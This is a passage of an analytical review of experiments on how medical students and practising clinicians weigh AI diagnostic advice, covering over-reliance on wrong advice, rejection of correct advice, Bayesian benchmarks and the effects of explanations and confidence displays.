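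A confidence display changes the benchmark from case to case. The student who starts at 30% should move to 97% if advice marked 95% is right 95% of the time, and to 72% if advice marked 60% is right 60% of the time. Khanna and colleagues use 73% for every case, even where the AI displayed probabilities for its two best options. By that standard, a student who sensibly moved less after a less confident recommendation would seem to have underweighted it.

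The benchmark also assumes the program's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, which is doubtful for diagnoses that look alike. Suppose the program calls 20% of pneumonias heart failure, and a student starts with 30% belief in heart failure and 70% in pneumonia. After the program suggests heart failure, the student's belief in it should rise to 61%, but the benchmark gives 82%. Under the standard formula, a student who reached 61% would appear to treat the program as 48% accurate.

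Finally, the benchmark assumes that the program's errors are independent of the user's for any given true diagnosis, although both usually read the same image. The table shows an invented example in which a doctor checks 100 X-rays for a fracture. In both rows the doctor is right 80 times and the program 70 times.

| Errors | Both right | Only doctor right | Only program right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
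| Independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Overlapping | 65 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

Before seeing the advice, the doctor should be 80% sure of any answer. If the program agrees, the doctor's confidence should rise to 90% if their errors are independent (56 correct out of 62), but only to 81% if their errors overlap (65 out of 80). If the program disagrees, the doctor's confidence should fall to 63% with independent errors, but only to 75% with overlapping errors. A doctor who barely reacts to the program is therefore right when errors overlap, but would look conservative against a benchmark that assumed independence.

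Overlapping errors do not always justify a small change in belief, though. If the program were instead right 80 times and the doctor 70, the doctor's confidence in a diagnosis that the program contradicted should fall to 37% if their errors were independent and to 25% if they overlapped. Overlap makes the more accurate of the two more likely to be right when they disagree. A benchmark that assumes independence can therefore understate users' conservatism when the program is more accurate than they are.

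Kovach and colleagues note that if researchers allow for any pattern of overlap, Bayes' rule can justify any change from a starting belief strictly between 0 and 100%. The test then proves nothing, so researchers have to estimate the overlap from data. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI. To prevent radiologists from remembering the AI's predictions during the unaided readings, they either left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient or had the radiologist read every patient without the AI first. From the unaided readings, they estimated how likely disease was for each combination of the radiologist's probability and the AI's, and used these estimates as the benchmark. They treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the truth.

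This method needs a lot of data, but a hospital can make a rougher check with the counts it already has. In the 200 invented fracture cases used earlier to illustrate the reliance patterns, the users' first answers were wrong 70 times and the program was wrong 50 times. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 17 or 18 cases. Both were wrong in 20, so a benchmark that assumes independence would be a fair approximation for those users.

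## What experiments on medical students found

Medical students who receive AI advice tend to follow it too readily. In an experiment in Wuhan, China, they treated a program that was right 73% of the time as though it were right more often. In three other experiments, wrong advice or misleading explanations sharply lowered students' accuracy. In one of these, on ear infections, students also rejected about half of the correct advice that could have helped them.

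### Prescribing with GPT-4o's advice

Khanna and colleagues ran the Wuhan experiment with 257 students in their fourth to sixth years of medical school. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of 817 exam questions, each with five drugs to choose from and one right answer. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which answered 73.4% of the bank's questions correctly. The students averaged 61.7% without help on ten warm-up questions from the same bank, so most of them could have scored higher by using the advice well.

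Students gave probabilities for the five drugs before and after the advice, and predicted how much more concentrated those probabilities would become. They earned about $15 on average, roughly five times the local hourly minimum wage, and better final answers also increased a donation to patients with the nerve disease ALS. Students were told in the instructions that the AI was right more than 70% of the time and that they would see the correct answer at the end of each case, so they had a fair idea of how good the AI was and some chance to learn more as they went along.

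About half of the students saw one recommended drug, and the others saw two drugs with a probability for each. Within each format, half of the students also read an explanation. One question concerned a 68-year-old man who had previously had a heart attack and had very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. In the two-drug format, the AI gave atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%, and its explanation described why atorvastatin should come first and when fenofibrate might help.

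The table shows the average probability that students gave the right drug after the advice, which Khanna and colleagues call accuracy.

| Advice shown | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 68.1% | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 67.7% | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| One drug, explained | 72.1% | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 70.4% | 91.7% | 11.6% |

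Explanations made students more likely to choose the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Across both formats, they raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in nearly three-quarters of cases, so the net gain was about 3.3 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the same paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would leave a smaller net benefit.

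Students who started with the right drug lost the most. When the AI recommended a wrong one, they ended with an average probability of 36% on the right drug if they saw no explanation and 21% if they saw one. Students who started with a wrong drug and received correct advice ended with 75% on the right drug without an explanation and 88% with one. Under the Bayesian benchmark for five options, someone should finish at 88% after starting at about 41%, and that starting probability is high for a drug that was not their first choice. These students therefore do not seem to have underweighted the advice. However, the paper reports average probabilities, not counts of reliance patterns, so a rejection rate can't be calculated from it.

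Khanna and colleagues think that explanations mislead because GPT-4o's explanations are just as fluent for a wrong drug as for a right one, and students take fluency as a sign of accuracy. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how persuasive the explanations were. They also found that explanations of wrong advice lowered scores by 12.4 points among students whose first answers were better than average but who were less sure of them than average. This was the largest drop among the four groups compared. However, it came from an exploratory analysis, and the tests for differences between the groups were mostly inconclusive.

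### Why the accuracy figures flatter certainty

Average probability on the right answer is an awkward measure because people can score higher by overstating their confidence. Suppose a student knows only that the AI is right 73% of the time. A student who reports that honestly, giving each recommendation 73% and splitting the rest evenly among the other drugs, puts an average of 55% on the right drug. With the same knowledge, a student who gives every recommendation 100% averages 73%, which is higher than any of the four groups.

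The quadratic score that determined the students' pay does not have this flaw. In the preregistration, a public plan filed as the experiment was getting under way, Khanna (2025), in *Belief Updating under AI Advice*, named that score as the measure of accuracy. The published averages are enough to work it out, since the payment formula can be rewritten as:

Payment in yuan = 1 + 2 × (probability on the right drug) − (sum of the five squared probabilities)

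Without explanations, students put an average of 67.9% on the right drug, and the sum of squares averaged 0.877. With explanations, the figures were 71.2% and 0.912. The average final answer was therefore worth about 1.48 yuan without an explanation and 1.51 yuan with one, out of a possible 2. The average is still slightly higher with explanations, but the difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the 0.14 to 0.17 that Khanna expected the experiment to be able to detect between groups.

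A student who knew nothing and assigned 73% to every AI recommendation would have earned about 1.56 yuan, more than the average student in either condition. The real students could add medical knowledge to the advice, but they earned less because they were too certain. Even when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, the squares of the probabilities they assigned summed to 0.84 on average, equivalent to putting about 91% on one drug and 9% on another. When the AI was wrong and gave an explanation, the average was 0.886, equivalent to about 94% on one drug.

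### One recommendation or two with probabilities

Explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points in the two-drug format and 3.1 points in the one-drug format. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, perhaps because a convincing explanation removes the doubt that a figure such as 70% would otherwise raise. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the two losses have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points. The 3.5-point difference therefore has a standard error of about 3.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

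When the AI was wrong, students put more probability on the right drug in the two-drug format than in the one-drug format, both without explanations (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%). Explanations reduced that probability more in the two-drug format, partly because it started higher. When the AI was right, students did 3 to 4 points worse in the two-drug format. Overall, the two formats were roughly even without explanations, and the one-drug format was 1.7 points ahead with them.

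These results do not isolate the effect of showing a probability, because the two-drug format also named a second drug, and no group saw a single drug with its probability. When the AI's first choice was wrong, its second was presumably sometimes right, but students in the one-drug groups never saw it. In the example above, if fenofibrate had been the answer, students in the two-drug format would have seen it listed at 30%. The explanations also differed, since those in the two-drug format discussed both drugs. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as carrying identical information, which is true only in their mathematical model, where the AI's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other four drugs.

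The probabilities themselves may have been nearly useless. In a calculation about when to show explanations, Khanna and colleagues report that the AI's confidence exceeded 85% in about half of cases, and that the AI was right in 74.4% of those. It must have been right in about 72% of the rest. If students saw the same probabilities, the high ones were poorly calibrated and gave them almost no help in deciding which advice to trust. The experiment would then have tested uninformative probabilities, and a well-calibrated display might do better.

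It is also unclear how students were assigned to groups. Khanna planned to give everyone in a session the same kind of advice. The paper describes sessions of about 20 students, or roughly 13 sessions in all. If each session received only one kind of advice, differences between sessions could be mistaken for effects of the format, and the published margins of error would be too narrow. Differences of one or two points between formats therefore deserve little weight.

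### Whether any group moved too little

The next table sets each group's implied accuracy beside the share of cases in which it was above 73%, the AI's true accuracy.

| Advice shown | Implied accuracy, AI right | Implied accuracy, AI wrong | Cases above 73%, AI right | Cases above 73%, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 90.2% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 77.7% | 71.7% | 70.2% | 63.5% |
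| One drug, explained | 94.5% | 78.6% | 92.0% | 77.0% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 81.9% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 76.2% |

The experiment's main finding was over-reliance, and no group moved less than the 73% benchmark overall. Students who saw two drugs without an explanation averaged 71.7% when the AI was wrong. This was the only average below 73%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The same group averaged about 76% when right and wrong advice are combined. The paper's tables disagree about how many cases fall into each category, but either count gives about the same combined average.

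The shares in the last two columns are less sensitive than the averages to a few final answers of 100%, and they agree with the averages, with most cases above the benchmark in every group. When the AI was right and gave no explanation, about 14% of cases with one drug and 30% with two were at or below the benchmark. This difference is the experiment's strongest evidence that a display can increase conservatism, but it is weak. A student who revises their belief less because the screen shows 60% may be responding sensibly, and a student who keeps some belief in the second drug will have a lower implied accuracy for that reason alone.

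The size of students' belief shifts suggests a smaller difference between the formats. Without explanations, students shifted their belief in the AI's chosen drug by an average of 35 points when the AI was right and 48 points when it was wrong. After adjusting for students' characteristics, Khanna and colleagues found that the one-drug format produced shifts 2 points larger than the two-drug format when the AI was right and 5 or 6 points larger when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant. Implied accuracy rises steeply as a final belief nears 100%, so much of the gap in implied accuracy between the formats may come from the last few points of the belief scale.

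Explanations, by contrast, moved students further toward the AI's advice. In the two-drug format, they added about 5 points to the shift when the AI was right and 10 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues take the larger shifts after wrong advice as a sign that students could not tell good advice from bad. But students had less room to move when the AI was right, because they had often already chosen the same drug. Their average belief in that drug was 87% after the advice, so it must have been at least 53% before. Implied accuracy, which accounts for students' starting beliefs, was higher for right advice than for wrong in all four groups, so students had some ability to tell the two apart.

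Before they saw any advice, the students were also optimistic about how much they would learn from it. Their predictions implied that they expected the AI to settle the question about 85% of the time in the one-drug format without explanations, and about 70% of the time in the two-drug format.

Whether such behaviour counts as over-reliance depends on how accurate the program is. Students who read an explanation for a single drug responded as if GPT-4o were right about 90% of the time. The same response to a program that was right 95% of the time would be conservatism bias, because the students would be adjusting their judgements too little.

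### Mistakes that students would not have made alone

Some of the students whom GPT-4o misled may have had little idea of the answer, because exam questions are hard. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave 86 first- and third-year medical students a task that they could do almost perfectly without help. The students diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether each imaginary tissue sample, a square of 2,500 cells, had more dark cells or more light ones. Half of the students worked alone. The others saw the AI's verdict, "positive" or "negative", above each sample. The AI diagnosed 50 of the 60 samples correctly and was wrong about the other ten, which were all the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

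On those ten samples, students with the AI made errors 35% of the time, compared with 1% for students working alone, so the advice must have caused nearly all of the additional errors. This is strong evidence of automation bias, even though nobody recorded the students' first answers.

The effect persisted after the AI was switched off. When both groups classified new samples without it, the students who had used it got 26% of the 40/60 samples wrong, against 1% in the other group. Both groups also saw samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Students who had used the AI gave 76% of these the label that it had wrongly given the 40/60 samples, compared with 39% for the others. Some students seem to have shifted the line they drew between healthy and diseased tissue. If they had only been deferring to the AI to save effort, they could have gone back to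 the rule once the AI was gone.

The students received no feedback on their performance. Among those who used the AI, students who made more errors on the 40/60 samples tended to rate it as more helpful (correlation 0.74).

Vicente and colleagues could not have detected conservatism bias with this design. Students saw the advice from the start, so they had no earlier recorded answer to keep, and the task was so easy that they made almost no mistakes for correct advice to fix. The advice was also shown without any indication of confidence.

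In the third experiment, the questions were instead too hard. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students to receive no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), each group had 37 students, none of whom had begun their main clinical rotations, and they answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers wrote each misleading explanation to promote a particular wrong option, often by drawing a false conclusion from true premises.

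Students answered 21% of questions correctly with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. Students shown a misleading explanation chose the option it promoted about 64% of the time (70% of their wrong answers), compared with about 20% for students shown no explanation. For the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation.

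Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from bad explanations outweighs the benefit from good ones. The figures for correct explanations are puzzling, though. Guessing would score 20% on questions with five options, so the students had little knowledge that would lead them to reject the advice. If they followed misleading explanations 64% of the time, correct ones that pointed just as plainly to an answer should have raised their score far above 23%. It seems more likely that the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option than that the students were unusually resistant to correct advice. The students did not record an answer before reading the explanation, so the trial cannot test this by checking whether they kept their own answers. Solan notes that the journal released the paper before editing it and warned that it might contain errors.

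Correct and misleading explanations both made students more confident. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one. Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who read misleading explanations were equally confident in both.

### Students who erred in both directions

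The experiment on ear infections used the human-first order, so it can reveal both biases. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 people in Sweden, 73 in the medical-student group and the rest primary care doctors. They looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and chose between a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with probability scores supposedly from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the scores, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

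The students' accuracy rose from 64% to 74% with the AI's advice. It rose from 69% to 83% on photographs where the advice was correct, and fell from 35% to 17% on the three where it was wrong. Accepting the AI's highest-scoring diagnosis every time would have given them 86%.

Hedman and colleagues calculated odds ratios for automation bias and conservatism bias, which they called "detrimental algorithmic aversion". Students had the highest ratio for both, at 1.4 for automation bias and 1.1 for conservatism bias. Combined with the accuracy figures, these ratios imply that students kept a wrong answer after correct advice about 52% of the time and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice about 58% of the time.

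Both percentages should be treated with caution. The automation bias figure comes from only about 77 student judgments of three photographs, which participants had found harder than the rest even before they saw the advice. People also changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. Across all 259 participants, 284 (9%) of the 3,132 cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right ended with a switch to a wrong answer. Some of the other changes must also have been unrelated to the advice. And because the photographs came back in a different order, a student who repeated a mistake may have misread the eardrum again instead of holding on to the earlier answer. Some reluctance to follow the advice was also reasonable, because nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was.

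Everyone in the Swedish study saw the same kind of probability scores, so the study cannot show whether another confidence display would have changed the rate of rejection. The Wuhan experiment varied the format but did not count rejections. Neither Vicente and colleagues nor Teng and colleagues tested confidence displays. The claim that some displays make conservatism bias worse therefore rests on evidence from other groups, such as the people who solved logic puzzles for Fregosi and colleagues. Testing the claim on students would not be hard. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot exercise in which second-year students rank their diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and researchers could run a similar exercise with different displays.

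Students can also do better than the AI that advises them. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, found that students who used a language model to diagnose rheumatic diseases were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone. If they had accepted every suggestion, they could only have matched the model, so they must have used some judgement of their own.

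### Why students may differ from experienced clinicians

Students have more to gain from advice because they know less. In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, medical students and experts marked out anatomy in images from pituitary surgery. With AI help, the share of the structure that students missed fell from 28.2% to 17.3%, while the share that experts missed barely changed, from 18.1% to 17.4%. The experts may have improved so little because they had little to learn from the advice, rather than because they were stubborn.

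How much someone should defer to the AI also depends on how much they know. The Wuhan students were less accurate than the AI, so those who could not tell good advice from bad would do well to follow it. A doctor who was right 90% of the time on the same questions would do better to ignore it, and could put patients at risk by deferring as often as would suit a student.

Experience may also help people recognise bad advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes a study in which wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, and resistance to bad advice increased with clinical experience.

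In the Swedish study, doctors with at least 11 years of experience had lower ratios than students for both automation bias (0.9) and conservatism bias (0.68), so they were a little better than students at telling good advice from bad. Their first answers were wrong in about 177 (29%) of the 612 cases with correct advice. A ratio of 0.68 across all 714 of their cases means that they rejected the advice in about 74 of those 177 (42%). They gave up about 47% of the correct answers that wrong advice contradicted. Their accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%, a drop of 20 percentage points compared with 18 for the students, although Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors.

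Vicente and colleagues suggest that trainees treat an AI with a reputation for expertise as a model to imitate, much as they would a senior colleague. Yaniv's account of advice-taking also implies that students should follow advice more readily, because people with fewer reasons for their own answer should give it up more easily. On that account, experienced doctors should reject correct advice more often than students do, but in the Swedish study they rejected it less often.

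## How often practising clinicians reject correct advice, and why

In several experiments that recorded a first answer, practising clinicians who began with a wrong diagnosis rejected most of the correct advice they received. In other experiments, clinicians accepted wrong advice about half the time. These results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The difference also seems to depend on when clinicians saw the advice, how much they knew and what they could check the advice against.

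### Six diagnostic settings

Cabitza et al.'s *Calibrating Reliance* pooled results from 314 medical professionals, who all made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, seven orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The other 274 watched short endoscopy videos to judge the risk of bleeding, look for inflammation or grade ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. The AI programs, most of them simulated, were right 70 to 80% of the time.

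When the AI disagreed, participants kept their first answer 72% of the time. This includes cases where they were right to keep it, so it is not the rate at which they rejected correct advice. The table gives the two biases separately as log odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive values indicate the bias and negative values the opposite tendency.

| Setting | Kept first answer when AI disagreed | Conservatism bias | Automation bias |
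|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 87% | 1.80 (1.20 to 2.40) | −2.10 (−3.10 to −1.10) |
| Spinal X-ray | 56% | −1.30 (−2.30 to −0.30) | −2.00 (−3.00 to −1.00) |
| ECG | 68% | 0.20 (−0.50 to 0.90) | −1.50 (−2.60 to −0.40) |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 70% | 0.40 (−0.20 to 1.00) | −1.60 (−2.10 to −1.10) |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 74% | 0.70 (0.10 to 1.30) | −1.70 (−2.20 to −1.20) |
| Endoscopy, colitis severity | 73% | 0.80 (0.20 to 1.40) | −1.20 (−1.70 to −0.70) |
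| Pooled | 72% | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.90) | −1.50 (−1.70 to −1.30) |

The paper's text and table give different pooled values. The text gives 0.56 for conservatism bias (0.18 to 0.95) and −1.83 for automation bias (−2.15 to −1.51). On either set of figures, participants rejected roughly 60 to 65% of the correct advice that could have helped them, and gave up about 15 to 20% of the correct answers that wrong advice contradicted.

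The pooled conservatism figure is less certain than either interval suggests. Cabitza and colleagues say they used a random-effects model, which allows the true size of the bias to differ between settings. Applying that model to the intervals in their table gives about 0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.2, which includes zero. The three endoscopy settings also drew on a single pool of 274 clinicians, so the six settings cover only four groups of people.

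Clinicians can have a high score without harming their own results. Campagner and colleagues, who analysed the same experiments in more detail, report that the radiologists read about 79% of the knee scans correctly unaided, while the program read about 80% correctly. When two equally accurate readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right about half the time. Radiologists who could not tell good advice from bad therefore lost almost nothing by ignoring all of it. The ECG readers, who showed no clear conservatism bias, had much more to gain from the advice, since they were right 56% of the time and the program was right 70% of the time.

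The spinal X-ray doctors reversed the usual pattern. They accepted correct advice three or four times as often as they rejected it, yet resisted wrong advice as firmly as anyone else. Campagner and colleagues found the same tendency in residents, specialists and sub-specialists, so inexperience does not explain it. However, the study included only 84 diagnoses, from seven doctors reading 12 images each. The doctors were more accurate on average than the program, which was right 78% of the time, so at most 18 of their first diagnoses can have been wrong. That is too few to show that spinal X-rays differ from other tasks.

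### Dermatologists and endoscopists

The program was clearly more accurate than the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested, so they had good reason to take its advice. But in the 1,384 cases where a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the dermatologists corrected only 139 answers (10%). They were much better at resisting wrong advice, keeping 487 of the 569 correct answers that it contradicted (86%).

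Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%. The program was right on 79% of the images, and the researchers had told participants that it was about 80% accurate. In 1,953 cases, either the dermatologist's first answer or the program's answer was right, but not both. The dermatologists finished with the right answer in 626 of these cases (32%). They would have been right in 1,384 (71%) if they had always followed the program.

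The scoring may exaggerate the rejection rate, because it counted any slider position from 41 to 60 as wrong, even if the dermatologist had moved towards correct advice. But Küper and colleagues also measured how far dermatologists moved the slider, which does not depend on that rule. On average, the dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the advice, compared with 27% for the students who dated historical events in Yaniv's experiment.

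In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists to judge whether videos of Barrett's oesophagus showed early cancer or precancerous tissue. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. For half of the videos, the endoscopists gave a diagnosis without the AI, then watched again with the AI's coloured overlay marking suspicious areas.

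Roser and colleagues report that the endoscopists disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. That percentage is of all 1,034 decisions, including the many in which the endoscopist had already reached the right diagnosis. The relevant cases for conservatism bias are the 240 in which the endoscopists started with a wrong diagnosis and received correct advice. They kept the wrong diagnosis in 154 of these (64%), which is close to the pooled result from the six settings. They also gave up 20 of the 70 correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted (29%), about twice the dermatologists' rate.

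According to Roser and colleagues, blind trust in the AI would have led to correct assessments in around 16% more cases. That figure does not subtract the 55 cases in which the AI was wrong and the endoscopist finished with the right answer. Subtracting them leaves a gain of 110 cases, or about 11 percentage points, which is still large.

### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

An influential earlier experiment found the opposite problem, that doctors often follow wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Of those two X-rays, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors diagnosed both wrongly. Only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others diagnosed both correctly.

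*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Participants read 21 short case descriptions, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and chose whether to accept the recommendation. They rejected 16% of the correct recommendations, or 13% excluding the 50 decisions that participants failed to record in time. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%). Participants learned after every case whether the advice had been right, and it was wrong slightly more than half the time, so they had good reason to be careful.

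*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. They decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to the drug, but the labels meant nothing.

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others, and came to believe it worked better in the first group. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero for both groups. The physicians still rated it 68 out of 100 for "highly sensitive"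 patients and 47 for the others.

### Why the results point in different directions

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers count harm from wrong advice. Küper and colleagues counted wrong advice as harmful only if the dermatologist had already given the right answer. Gaube and colleagues did not record doctors' answers before showing them the advice, so their figures include doctors who would have misread the X-ray anyway.

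In the randomised study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the program ran in the background and physicians could not see its suggestions, their diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), which suggests how often doctors may make the same error as the AI without being influenced by it. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, and it is far smaller than the 57% that a study without the hidden condition would have reported.

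Participants in the nurse-dominant pilot rejected 16% of correct recommendations, but this figure has the same weakness. Many of them would presumably have reached the recommended diagnosis on their own, so the figure cannot be compared with the dermatologists' 90%.

When doctors see the advice probably matters too. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis shown alongside the X-ray becomes the doctor's starting point, and that the doctor then looks for features that fit it. The physicians whom Vinas and colleagues tested seem to have treated the AI's label this way. They stuck with it despite contrary evidence from 60 patients, much as a dermatologist sticks with a first diagnosis. If people favour whichever opinion comes first, having doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the advice will tend to produce conservatism bias, while showing them the advice first will tend to produce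 automation bias.

An experiment on ear disease fits this idea but does not prove it. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 hospital doctors to diagnose 100 images unaided. Three months later the doctors diagnosed the same images with the AI's answer visible from the start. Where a doctor's original diagnosis had differed from the AI's, the new diagnosis matched the AI's 79% of the time, compared with 28% in the six pooled settings. But this AI was right on 95% of the images, whereas the doctors alone had been right on between 54% and 79%, depending on seniority, so they had good reason to follow it whether they saw its answer before or after making their own diagnosis.

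The order in which clinicians give their own answer and see the advice cannot be the whole explanation, because some follow wrong advice even after answering first. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Correct advice on everyday cases raised their accuracy from 74% to 87%, and wrong advice lowered it by 24 percentage points. The dermatologists did a similar task in the same order, but correct advice raised their accuracy by only 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7. The most obvious difference between the two groups is that dermatologists have much more experience with skin lesions.

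Clinicians seem to rely on advice when they have little knowledge of their own to check it against. The physicians treating the invented disease had no relevant knowledge and could test the labels only by tracking which patients recovered. In the nurse-dominant pilot, participants rated wrong advice as less trustworthy than correct advice, but the gap was smaller on cases they found difficult. Among the X-rays that Gaube and colleagues used, wrong advice was especially damaging when the abnormality was in a place that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart.

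The endoscopists rejected most of the correct advice that could have helped them, on a task that is difficult even for experts. Clinicians may keep their own answer because they think they have checked the advice, even when they lack the skill to check it reliably.

### Possible causes of rejection

Yaniv proposed that people discount advice because they can see the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. None of the clinician experiments described here varied how easily participants could recall their own reasons, so they offer only indirect evidence. If the explanation is right, showing the program's reasons should reduce rejection. For half of the scans in the knee MRI study, radiologists saw a map with colours marking the areas that had most influenced the program. Campagner and colleagues reported plain odds ratios for conservatism bias of 4.2 with maps and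 3.5 without them among specialists, and 8.7 with maps and 6.4 without them among sub-specialists. The intervals overlap widely, but there is no sign that the maps helped.

However, a map is a poor test of Yaniv's idea because it shows where the program found something but not why it matters. The spinal X-ray doctors, who accepted most correct advice, saw similar maps on every image. In interviews, many of the endoscopists could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said only that it "did not feel right". They may have been relying on visual impressions that they could not put into words. This also complicates Yaniv's explanation, because they were not weighing clear reasons of their own against advice that came without any.

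Researchers have examined confidence in one's own expertise more directly, though mostly by comparing people who already differ in experience. Among ECG readers who saw advice without an explanation, experts had a conservatism ratio of 3.8 and novices 0.5, a statistically significant difference. In the Barrett's experiment, experts rejected 72% of the correct advice that could have helped them and non-experts 62%, but the experiment included only four experts. In the study of endoscopy videos, specialists and trainees hardly differed. In the Swedish study of ear infections, experienced doctors rejected correct advice less often than students did.

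Experience also explained little of the rejection among the dermatologists. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the program less. They estimated that an extra 30 years of experience would, by lowering trust, reduce the weight given to advice by about 3 percentage points, which is far too little to account for a 90% rejection rate.

Confidence in a particular diagnosis may matter more than seniority, but it can be useful as well as harmful. Küper and colleagues counted dermatologists as confident in a diagnosis when they set a slider near either end of the scale. Confident dermatologists were more likely to keep correct answers after wrong advice, but there was no significant link between confidence and rejecting correct advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a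 review of earlier research, also reports that experts and more self-confident users followed wrong advice less often. In a study by Campagner and colleagues, confident radiologists appeared to reject more correct knee MRI advice than unconfident ones when they saw no map, while confident doctors reading spinal X-rays appeared to reject less, but neither difference was statistically clear.

Responsibility for the outcome is a plausible cause, because the doctor remains answerable for the diagnosis whatever the program recommends. Küper and colleagues suggest that the higher risk of medical decisions may help explain why dermatologists took less advice than lay people did in an earlier experiment on dating works of art. But the two groups also differed in expertise and trust, and neither experiment varied how much responsibility participants had. The dermatologists were anonymous volunteers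 looking at pictures, with no patient to harm, so any effect of responsibility must have been a habit carried over from work. Responsibility could also make people take more advice, as it apparently did when Harvey and Fischer's participants took more advice on their most important judgments.

Doubt about the tool is the cause with the most direct evidence, and its effect appears to be small. The dermatologists who reported more trust in the program accepted more correct advice. Küper and colleagues say that trust explained 24% of the variation between dermatologists in how much correct advice they accepted, but their test statistic implies about 6%. They appear to have mistaken the correlation coefficient, 0.24, for its square. The dermatologists answered the trust questions after the task, so some may have reported low trust because they had often disagreed with the program. The program's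 five mistakes may have added to their doubts, since the researchers chose them at random and some may have been obvious to a specialist.

Gaube and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, randomly labelling the same advice as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate under both labels. Their doubts about the source seem to have affected their ratings of the advice more than their use of it.

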